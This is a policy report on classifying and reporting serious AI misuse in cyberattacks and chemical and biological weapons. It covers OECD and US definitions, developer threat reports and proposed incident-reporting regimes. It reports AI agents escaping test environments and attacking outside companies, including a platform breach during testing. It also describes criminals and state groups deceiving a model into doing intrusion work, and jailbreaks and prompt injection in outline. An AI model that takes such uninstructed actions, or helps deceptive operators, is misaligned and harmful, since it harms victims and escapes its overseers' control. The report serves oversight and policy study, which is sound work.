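# Reporting Serious AI Misuse in Cyberattacks and in Chemical and Biological Weapons

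## What counts as serious AI misuse, and how does it differ from other AI incidents?

Serious AI misuse occurs when a person or group deliberately uses a frontier model to attempt or carry out a damaging cyberattack or a chemical or biological attack. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and laws usually define them by the computing power used to train them. A developer is the company that trains such a model and offers it to others. Developers try to make their models refuse dangerous requests, and they monitor accounts for signs of abuse. As a result, they are often the first to learn of an attempt, and sometimes the only people outside the plot who know.

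Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long had systems for reporting accidents and near misses. AI has few, and specialists do not agree on what information they should collect. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no consensus even on the meaning of "incident". Four simplified cases help distinguish the terms.

- Case A: An account seeks a model's help with a toxin for weeks, until the developer blocks it.
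- Case B: Criminals use a model to break into hospitals' computer systems and cause losses of several million dollars.
- Case C: An outside researcher finds a flaw that makes several developers' models give help with chemical weapons.
- Case D: An AI agent, meaning a model that takes actions through software tools, attacks an outside company during a test, though nobody told it to. The case follows the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026.

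### Misuse, control incidents and routine incidents

Cases A and B are misuse because a person wants the harm and directs the model towards it. In case D, nobody wanted or ordered the attack. The agent went beyond the limits of its task, and US agencies now call such an event a control incident.

Most AI incidents are neither, such as when a chatbot gives wrong medical advice or a hiring system turns down applicants because of their sex. These are routine AI incidents, meaning harms or failures that anyone can describe in public without helping an attacker. A routine incident can still be grave, as when a driverless car kills a pedestrian, but a full account of the crash helps other engineers and gives a would-be murderer almost nothing. A full account of case A could help an attacker, because it might show which questions the model answered before the developer stepped in. True information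 whose spread could help someone cause harm is called an information hazard.

Misuse differs from innocent use in the person's intentions, which a developer has to infer from text. A toxicology student and a poisoner may ask some of the same questions, as may a hired security tester and a criminal hacker. Any rule about misuse is therefore hard to apply with certainty, most of all in cases where the developer intervened early and nothing further happened.

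### Completed harms, thwarted attempts, flaws and capabilities

A completed harm, such as the hospital break-ins, has victims, a date and a cost. The hospitals know that someone broke in but may not know that the intruders used an AI model. The developer's records may show how the intruders used the model but not the damage they did, so neither the hospitals nor the developer can describe the whole event alone.

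A thwarted attempt leaves no victim and often no trace outside the developer's own records. It may be a near-miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. It is hard to judge how close the attempt came to causing harm, because that depends partly on uplift, the help the model gave beyond what the person could have got without it, and partly on what the person had already achieved by other means, which the developer cannot see. Blocking the person does not end the risk, since they can open an account with another developer the next day.

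In Case C, the researcher has found a safeguard flaw, a weakness that lets a user obtain help the developer meant the model to refuse, but there has been no attempt at misuse. A method of exploiting such a flaw is a jailbreak, and one that works across many kinds of harmful request is a universal jailbreak. Wei and Heim classify flaws separately from incidents. They treat a flaw as a condition of the system that becomes a precondition for an incident once the system interacts with the outside world, and an incident as an event that caused harm or could have.

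A report of a flaw that still works needs more careful handling than a report of a past event, because any reader could exploit the flaw. Software security specialists handle this through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw and publishes after an agreed delay, called an embargo. In the same practice, a safe harbour is a promise or a law that protects good-faith researchers or reporters from legal action or loss of access, and a clearinghouse is an independent body that receives reports, grades them and passes them to everyone affected. A clearinghouse would spare the researcher in case C from approaching each developer separately.

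A developer can discover a dangerous capability in a model without finding a flaw or an attacker. For example, tests before release might show that a new model can plan and carry out an intrusion into a company network with little human help. The model has not malfunctioned and nobody has misused it, but any future user might be able to use it for such an intrusion. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) therefore lists "capabilities of concern" separately from flaws and threats. Its examples are offensive cyber operations, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

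### The OECD's definitions

Much of the field borrows its vocabulary from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, start from harm. An AI incident, in their definition, is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm of at least one of these kinds:

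- injury or other harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" such an incident. A serious incident involves a death, serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of infrastructure, or serious harm of the other kinds. A serious hazard could plausibly lead to one of those outcomes. The most severe category is the AI disaster, a serious incident that disrupts a whole community and may exceed its capacity to cope.

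This scheme covers misuse, because Perset and Aranda count intentional misuse as a form of "use". They also class near-misses as hazards. Case A is therefore a hazard, and a serious one if the plan could plausibly have killed someone.

Case B is an incident, but it is less clearly a serious one than it looks. If the hospitals restore their computers from backups within a month, the disruption was serious but reversible, so the case fails the infrastructure test. It would then count as serious only if patients were harmed or the losses were large enough, since financial harm to an organisation counts as harm to property. Perset and Aranda let each jurisdiction decide what counts as serious.

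The scheme sorts events mostly by harm rather than by intent, and so does the reporting form that the OECD built on it. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reduced 88 candidate criteria to 29, made seven of them mandatory, and proposed that anyone should be able to report. It lists intentional misuse as one possible cause, alongside overreliance and human error. A uniform form suits comparison between countries, which was its purpose, but it gives a regulator no reason to handle a report of a toxin plot differently from a report of bad tax advice.

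Other definitions of "incident" include near-misses. Wei and Heim use such a definition, and so does the AI Incident Database, a public collection whose editors accept any "alleged harm or near harm event". The blocked account in case A is therefore an incident under some definitions and a hazard under others. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the main definitions and found that policy bodies mostly require harm that has happened, while broader definitions include potential harm. The paper also raises the question of how to count incidents. If a hundred users exploit the flaw in case C across four developers' models, there is no agreed rule for whether that is one incident, four or a hundred.

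### The US guidance of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and test AI agents. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Several developers had disclosed that summer that their models had escaped from test environments, according to The Vanguard USA. The agencies use "super intelligence", or SI, to mean what others call AI, not a future superhuman machine. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces the usage to an executive order that told federal agencies to replace the older term in official communications.

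The central term is "SI control incident". According to the National Law Review, such an incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether explicit or implicit, for defining the task's scope or ensuring human oversight. A control near-miss is an event that stopped short of an incident, although one was imminent or reasonably foreseeable.

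An action counts as "uninstructed", and so falls within the agencies' main category, only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. The agencies therefore treat an agent's actions as instructed when an attacker causes them by planting commands in text the agent reads (prompt injection) or by supplying a model that contains a hidden backdoor. They also distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident as US law defines it, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as in case D, where the developer had a control incident and the company its agent attacked had an ordinary intrusion.

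| Case | Who directed the harm? | OECD term | Control incident under the October 2026 guidance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: blocked toxin account | The account holder | Hazard, probably a serious one | No, a person gave the instructions |
| B: hospital break-ins | The criminals | Incident, possibly a serious one | No, people gave the instructions |
| C: flaw in several models | Nobody so far | Hazard | No, no agent took any action |
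| D: agent attacks a company | Nobody | Incident, if the company suffered harm | Yes |

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security firm Mitiga called the exclusion a blind spot and objected that the agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train and test agents. According to the executive, four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action by agents between July and October 2026, and about half of those reached an outside party that was not training or testing agents.

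There is a reasonable case for the agencies' distinction. Training and containment are the remedy when an agent exceeds its task unprompted, but if a criminal steered it, someone must also find the criminal. However, investigators may not know until late which of these happened, so a developer that must label the incident in the first days may choose wrongly. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop pointed out that AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

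NIST's wider plans include misuse, though its place in them is less settled. At the same workshop, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed two categories. "AI under attack" covers attacks on the AI system itself, such as model theft or prompt injection. "Misuse or malfunction" covers harm from the system's use or failure. The paper's examples of misuse include a criminal who uses a model to help create a bioweapon and a state that runs cyber operations through several accounts. Both resemble cases A and B, but the working definition requires that the system "caused harm", so a blocked attempt would not qualify.

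NIST has since set out a road map for turning these categories into guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and a "possible" Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, with no deadline for either. US developers have a federal text to follow for control incidents, but one for misuse is still only a possibility.

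### Sharing, reporting and response

Definitions determine which events count, but not what people should do with the information. For that, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three activities that policy debates often treat as one.

Information sharing is the continuing exchange of information about threats, flaws and lessons among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It does not need a particular event to trigger it, and participants take part because they trust one another. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority that a defined event has happened. The information goes one way, usually from company to government, and usually because a law or agreement requires it, although companies can also report by choice. Incident response is the work of containing the event, limiting the damage and recovering. The developer's technical, legal and security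 staff normally lead it, under time pressure.

In case B, a single developer might respond, report and share information within a week. It responds when its staff close the criminals' accounts and help the hospitals shut out the intruders. It reports when its lawyers notify the authority, and it shares information when its analysts tell other developers how to recognise the same group. Each recipient needs different facts. The other developers have little use for the hospitals' names, and the authority may not need the technical signs that identify the group.

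Because of this distinction, the Forum would keep formal reporting for events above a clear threshold and leave most near-misses, false alarms and early warning signs to voluntary channels, such as the sharing agreement its members signed in March 2025. It argues that companies will share less if joining a sharing group exposes them to new reporting duties. It adds that a duty to report does not create the capacity to act on reports, and that if the law defines reportable events too broadly, officials will receive so many notices that they miss the important ones.

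The Forum represents the companies that would have to report, and they have an interest in narrow duties, but the distinction between the three activities is sound. Where near-misses belong is a policy choice, and it matters a lot for serious misuse because case A is at most a near-miss. Under the Forum's approach, a developer that stopped a poisoning plot might have no duty to tell anyone. The October guidance asks developers to meet any applicable legal reporting duties and then to voluntarily share control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA.

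### Public incident databases

Anyone counting AI incidents today must rely largely on public databases, which draw mostly on the news. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which depends on volunteers. The database had received 5,866 submissions, 84 percent of them from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors send in articles they happen to come across, and human editors decide what to include.

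The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies on automation instead. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models examine about 1,000 AI-related events daily and label each one an incident, a hazard or unrelated. They then label the individual articles, and the most common label among these can replace the event's original one. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor. Some of these are duplicates, because the monitor is likely to record a new event when an article appears more than four days after the original event.

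Rising totals in either collection are hard to interpret. According to Mengesha and colleagues, a raw count reflects how often each use of AI leads to harm, how many people use AI, and how willing journalists and others are to report it. They describe a series of filters that an event must pass to enter a database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise AI's part in it, a record must survive and reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition.

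Serious misuse often fails to pass these filters. The developer that blocks the account in case A may be the only party with a record of it, and journalists cannot report the case unless the developer or an official discloses it. The hospitals in case B will make the news, but the articles may never mention an AI model. Mengesha and colleagues rate terrorism-related incidents as only moderately likely to appear, because governments suppress them for national security reasons. The OECD's *AI Incidents* likewise treats press coverage as a starting point, since many incidents never become public. The absence of toxin plots from these collections is therefore weak evidence that none occurred. Most of what outsiders know about such attempts comes from accounts published by developers.

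## What misuse in cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons has been found so far?

Criminals, spies and at least one political activist have used frontier models to break into real organisations and steal data. The evidence on chemical and biological weapons consists of alarming questions to chatbots, accounts that developers closed, and research that could serve either medicine or weapons, but none of it describes a completed attack.

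People use "misuse" to describe asking a dangerous question out of curiosity, stating an intention to hurt people, taking practical steps towards an attack, and causing harm. A large number of alarming questions may include none from anyone planning an attack. Even a completed attack does not prove that the model provided uplift, since the attacker might have done as well without it.

### Extortion and espionage in 2025

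Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and extort money. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a single month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude searched for weak points, helped during live intrusions, sorted the stolen files, used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands were generally $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, but occasionally higher.

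Anthropic closed the accounts and began building ways to detect this kind of activity. It also gave unnamed "key partners" technical indicators, which are traces that others can use to recognise the same attacker. In describing the case, Anthropic does not say how it noticed the criminal, whether it warned the victims or the police, or whether anyone paid. It argues that one person achieved what would otherwise have taken a criminal team. That is plausible given the number of victims, but the company does not compare this person with similar criminals who worked without AI.

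A second campaign, which Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025, drew far more attention. Anthropic believed the group behind it worked for the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The operators chose the targets and deceived Claude about their purpose. Claude then mapped networks, found and exploited weaknesses, and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value.

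Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Humans approved the main steps, such as the move from studying a network to attacking it. In a shorter version of the report, Anthropic estimates that they did this perhaps four to six times per hacking campaign.

The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, its staff traced the operation, closed accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. The public learned of the campaign on November 13, about two months after the first detection. Anthropic did not name the victims or the authorities.

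Many security specialists were unimpressed by Anthropic's report. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, traces that would let other defenders check their own systems. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, told a US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture", or rules that suited them, were manipulating the senator. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports disagreement over how autonomous the operation was. Critics in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* thought Anthropic had understated the human role, and some suspected a marketing motive.

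Anthropic also corrected its summary the day after publication. It had first reported thousands of requests per second, but at its peak the attack made thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The error matters because the 80 to 90 percent estimate is based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. The estimate may well be right, but nobody outside Anthropic can test it because the company released no logs.

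The share of work done by a model does not measure uplift either. A well-funded state group that gives a model nine tenths of the work may save time without doing anything new, and this group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools. Claude also wasted some of the operators' time by reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret, so they had to check its results.

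### Cyberattacks in 2026

Anthropic's next long account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), answers part of this criticism. Published in September, it covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and for several cases it lists indicators that defenders can look for. Five of the cyber cases stand out.

| Who acted | Targets and results | What the model did |
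|---|---|---|
| Operators whom Anthropic links to Russian state espionage | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe; they took mail from at least eight | Carried out much of the operation and reworked the group's tools when security products detected them |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data for ransom | Companies in technology, aviation and energy, among others; one theft exceeded a terabyte, and another reached the data of about 200 client organisations | Performed nearly all the work in at least one theft |
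| A Chinese-speaking group, two of them undergraduates | About 50 organisations; they took student data from an education company and citizen records from a government agency | Searched security products for unknown flaws and studied foreign government networks |
| A Russian-speaking criminal | Hotel-booking and financial platforms, then about 30 AI companies in four days; the criminal sought up to $2.5 million for one victim's data | Tested many targets in parallel, partly without supervision |
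| One French-speaking activist | 42 European political parties, media outlets and related bodies, with access to at least 14 | Helped to build attack tools and a site for looking up members of a political movement by name |

Outside evidence supports the first case. In July 2026 Microsoft published its own report on a method the group used against hotel guests, and Anthropic's attribution fits earlier public reporting on the Russian group Midnight Blizzard. This is much more evidence than critics had in November 2025, although they still cannot see what Claude was asked to do.

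For most of the five cases, Anthropic does not say what first caught its attention. It says in a general statement about all five that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". It mentions contacting victims only in the ShinyHunters case, and it gives no dates for any of these notifications.

Stolen credentials make such attackers harder to identify. The activist used other people's API keys for a month, so the activity appeared to come from those customers. (An API key is a code that lets a customer's software use a paid model account.) ShinyHunters affiliates also switched to their victims' keys after stealing them. The Russian-speaking criminal targeted AI companies partly for their keys and partly to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt to access the model failed.

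These five cases are the best published evidence that models increase the damage attackers can do. One activist got into at least 14 organisations. ShinyHunters affiliates went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic's investigators believe that such campaigns would previously have required teams of skilled people. This is an expert judgement rather than a measured comparison, but it is based on attacks on real victims.

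The same investigators caution that people still chose the targets and reviewed the results, and that in several of the most serious break-ins a human directed every step. Anthropic also states that none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique. Two of its own cases fit this claim less well, since the activist exploited an undocumented flaw and the Chinese-speaking group found new ones in security software. All the cyber misuse that Anthropic describes took place on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and it found none on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models.

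OpenAI has drawn a more modest conclusion from its own investigations. It reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it had disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, including some that ran scams or spread propaganda. The company saw attackers add AI to old methods to move faster, without gaining new offensive capability. It wrote this before Anthropic published the espionage report or the 2026 cases, so the two companies were not describing the same period.

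Three of OpenAI's cases from that time show how outside information can expose an account. *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes users developing malicious software. OpenAI linked them to Russian-speaking criminal groups because they posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel. In a second case study of the same name, OpenAI found that the activity of some Korean-language accounts overlapped with a security firm's report on attacks against South Korean diplomatic missions. *Phishing and scripting support* (2025) concerns accounts whose work matched Chinese intelligence interests, including Taiwan's semiconductor industry. Someone had reportedly sent phishing messages from the email address behind one of those accounts. All three cases concern the preparation of attacks, and OpenAI banned the accounts in each.

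By February 2026, OpenAI's selection of case studies had changed. Those in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are mostly scams and covert influence operations, and none is labeled an intrusion. Readers cannot tell whether OpenAI had found fewer intrusions or had picked different examples.

### Terrorism with conventional weapons

Some claims about AI and violence concern ordinary explosives rather than chemical or biological weapons, but they show how an armed group might use a model. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in Nigeria. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that both of the group's factions had set up AI units, and that contacts from the Islamic State had taught commanders how to get past safeguards. The members used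 ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

*Boko Haram Uses AI to Make Bombs, Plot Operations* (Aleke, 2026) reports that one former commander said AI advice had made the group's bombs more powerful. OpenAI replied that such use broke its policies, while Google and Anthropic said their models had protections against dangerous requests. In the replies Aleke reports, no company says whether it had noticed the group.

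The claim that AI improved the group's bombs is unproven. Former fighters can say that the bombs became stronger, but they can't say how much of the change came from a chatbot and how much from the group's own study and practice. Confident AI instructions can also fail badly. When fighters used AI to learn how to jump trenches on motorcycles, 18 died in training and eight made the jump.

The timing also limits the evidence. Juelich held the interviews in 2025 and 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). But the interviewees had last been involved with the groups in 2024, according to ADF Magazine, so their testimony concerns models and safeguards that developers have since replaced. It also took about two years to become public, and it was an academic who made it public.

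Juelich reports that some former members said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons, but that its use of AI "remains conventional". She takes this as a warning about chemical and biological weapons, not as evidence that anyone in the group sought AI help with them. In HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she urges governments to stop treating terrorist use of AI as hypothetical. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". These views are compatible, because AI can become routine in a terrorist group and make its familiar attacks somewhat more harmful without giving it a new kind of weapon.

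Two bombings in the United States in 2025 caused harm, and the authorities told the public about AI's part in them. The main suspect in a car bombing at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs had researched explosives with a chatbot, according to the FBI. He died in the blast, which injured four other people. Earlier that year, a soldier who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel had asked ChatGPT about explosives. NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025) covers both cases. The evidence does not show that either man needed the chatbot's answers.

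### Poisons and chemical weapons

The weakest evidence consists of questions whose purpose nobody outside OpenAI can judge. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation, which reported that hundreds of users asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. Some received step-by-step answers that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. The company suspended the users' accounts. OpenAI had rated GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it might help people with little education create biological hazards, but lowered the rating that autumn.

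The number is alarming, but it includes people who were only curious along with any who intended harm. The employees remarked on how easy the answers were to follow, but easy instructions may still be wrong. If the answers were correct, the safeguard failed whatever the users intended, so the episode is better evidence about the model than about how many users planned to poison someone.

Tests by specialists have the same limitation. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) describes how biosecurity experts testing public chatbots for The New York Times obtained detailed suggestions about dangerous pathogens. The tests showed what a knowledgeable person could get from a model by pressing it, but none of the testers was planning an attack.

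A husband is suing OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him with a toxic plant, according to the Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband*. He went to the police after finding a handwritten note. Prosecutors in North Carolina charged her with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence. Neither the attempt nor ChatGPT's alleged help has been proved, and even the husband alleges a domestic poisoning, not the use of a chemical weapon. OpenAI says that it banned the user and gave information to law enforcement as part of the investigation, but this doesn't establish whether it had noticed her before the police did.

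### Five biology cases

Anthropic's September 2026 account provides the fullest evidence on biology, describing five cases. To the company's knowledge, no private firm had published such evidence before. The people involved are working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. It withheld their institutions and countries because identifying the scientists could endanger them, and it left out technical details of the research.

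The first case began in May 2026, when an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could make it more dangerous. Such gain-of-function research can help vaccine developers, but the applicants planned to do it at a military institute, and that combination led Anthropic to investigate.

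Anthropic's staff discovered a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries the company does not serve. The platform's developers had set it up to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts that month, worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic, and informed the affected AI developers and government authorities. The operator returned within days. The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit some of the written results.

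In the second case, a researcher outside the United States spent several weeks using Claude to plan work on how a highly dangerous bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models block such content, so all the exchanges took place on models from Anthropic's weakest class. The company judges that these models gave limited, mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. In the third case, a customer of another reseller had Opus 5, a more capable model, draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it.

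Researchers in the last two cases used Claude to study and redesign venoms and toxins, mostly for declared medical purposes. One of them told Claude to keep the identity of certain toxins and viral proteins vague in progress reports for a national programme. Both projects went ahead largely unhindered, because Anthropic had designed its filters to keep novices away from known weapons, not to judge new research by experts. The company banned the accounts in May 2026 for breaking its rules on where customers may be located, so it did not have to decide whether the work was meant for weapons.

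The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological dangers, concludes that these cases settle the debate over whether anyone would try to misuse AI. Its *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, published in September 2026, also finds the risks manageable, because companies, researchers and governments are investing in safeguards and Anthropic reported disrupting every case.

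The biology cases don't fully support that reading. The scientists evaded access rules and sometimes hid what they were working on, which is suspicious, but a scientist with harmless aims might do much the same if the main obstacle was a ban on their country. Anthropic itself says the cases are not evidence that Claude is bringing a biological threat closer. The reassurance about disruption also needs qualifying, because the chikungunya platform resumed so quickly. The cases do show that state-linked laboratories doing dangerous research want American models and will go to some trouble to get them. Claude evidently saved some of these scientists time, but it is unknown whether it brought anyone closer to a weapon.

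### Gaps in the evidence

Each developer sees only its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the people behind a campaign may use different models at different stages. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic could see that the platform was sending difficult requests to a competitor, but it could not see the answers. The scientists also reached Claude through a service that kept no record of what they wrote, so Anthropic had an incomplete view of how they used its own model.

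Openly released models leave even less evidence. Anyone can download such a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and run it on their own computer. The developer cannot read those conversations or close an account, and investigators have no central log to search. Someone banned by one company can continue in private with an open model, and investigators may first learn of the misuse from a seized computer or an informer. The small number of published biology cases is therefore weak evidence of what people do with models that no developer can monitor.

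Skilled people are also less likely to appear in the published cases, so careless users probably make up too large a share of them. As Anthropic points out, anyone who openly states a wish to do harm is probably not very sophisticated, while a capable group can present each request as ordinary science. To identify such a group, investigators have to judge a long series of exchanges together with the person's institution and efforts at concealment.

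The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that it selected its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, and it gives few totals to compare them with. One exception comes from a 30-day search of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, which found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Publishing a case can earn a company credit for vigilance and advertise the power of its models, but it can also bring lawsuits and embarrassment. The public learned about the ChatGPT users who asked about poisons from a newspaper.

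Anthropic worked with authorities during the ten days after it detected the espionage campaign, and it informed governments about the chikungunya platform when its investigation ended in May 2026. In neither case did it name an agency or give an exact date. The public waited about two months for the first account and about four for the second. A company can also ban a user without warning the authorities, as happened in a case unrelated to hacking, chemicals or biology. OpenAI banned a Canadian user in June 2025 after its systems flagged possible violent activity, but did not refer her to the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Police allege that she killed eight people the following February.

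Public incident counts cannot fill these gaps. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, draws on statistics of publicly recorded AI incidents, model tests and expert assessments. Like the OECD, it uses "incident" only for events that caused harm. By that definition, the 2026 break-ins would count if someone publicly recorded AI's part in them. The five biology cases would not count, and neither would the hundreds of questions about poisons and bioweapons unless an injury followed.

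Such a count could stay flat while developers blocked more and more biological plots. The World Internet Conference's assessment concludes that misuse and crime already cause considerable harm, but that the conditions that could lead to a catastrophe remain poorly understood. This is broadly consistent with the published cases.

Official reporting might eventually supply better figures, but few countries are ready for it. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries, using information up to August 31, 2026, and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses.

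## Why might such misuse need reporting rules of its own?

The case for separate rules rests on four claims: the harm can be too large to wait until it happens before reporting, a report can help an attacker, few recipients can do anything useful with a report, and cases are so rare that each one is worth investigating. All four apply fairly well to biological weapons but less well to cyberattacks. Some unintended incidents can also cause harm on that scale, so scale alone does not justify a category defined by misuse.

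### Harm too large to wait for

In the nine US industries that Wei and Heim studied, reporting is generally mandatory for severe harm, such as deaths and serious injuries, and mostly voluntary for near-misses. This works for frequent accidents that each do limited harm, because engineers can learn from one before the next happens. But it is a poor fit for engineered pathogens, because the first event a developer had to report might be an epidemic.

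Nobody has good figures for how likely such a disaster is. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, concedes that catastrophic effects are still theoretical but argues that the capabilities, especially in cyber operations, are not. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, developers and government AI institutes now consider a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terror attack a credible concern. Early reporting can be justified even if the probability is low, as long as the possible harm is large enough to make a modest number of false alarms acceptable.

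Without a duty to report, companies can be slow to disclose incidents. Hugging Face disclosed on July 16, 2026 that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, OpenAI and other companies then disclosed further breakouts, often weeks or months after they occurred and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them.

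These were control incidents, in which no person ordered the attack. They show why grave dangers need early reports, but also that such dangers can arise without a malicious user.

### Frontier AI as a "security-critical" sector

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) gives the most developed version of the argument from scale. Ortega, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, coined the term "security-critical" for sectors that pose extreme risks to national security and could, at worst, kill thousands of people in a short time. The paper lists four such sectors: civilian nuclear power, aviation, dual-use life science (research that could serve either medicine or weapons) and frontier AI.

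The evidence for the three older sectors is partly historical and partly estimated. A 1975 US government study estimated that the worst reactor accident would cause 3,000 deaths soon afterwards and up to 60,000 later deaths from cancer. The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed about 3,000 people. By one estimate, a pandemic pathogen that escaped from a laboratory could kill tens of millions.

Ortega includes AI in this group because of a forecast about its risks. In 2025, Ortega judged that the models then available probably did not threaten national security, but noted that OpenAI's risk ratings for its models had risen from low to medium within months. Ortega reasons that if the worst cases in AI are like those in the older sectors, those sectors' reporting rules are good templates for AI.

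Those rules require reports of events that harmed nobody. In 2024 a US nuclear operator had to report that a plant's secondary containment had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested the reactor would melt down. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US government agency that funds medical research, expects notice within 24 hours when a genetically engineered organism escapes containment, even if it was never close to making anyone ill.

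Ortega's proposal for AI has three phases:

- **Preparation.** Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk of, for example, a large cyberattack. An incident is then any event that weakens a claim in that document.
- **Rapid response.** The developer notifies a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering the incident. The agency coordinates containment where necessary.
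- **Hardening defences.** The agency can demand records and access to the model to find out what went wrong. It can then order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

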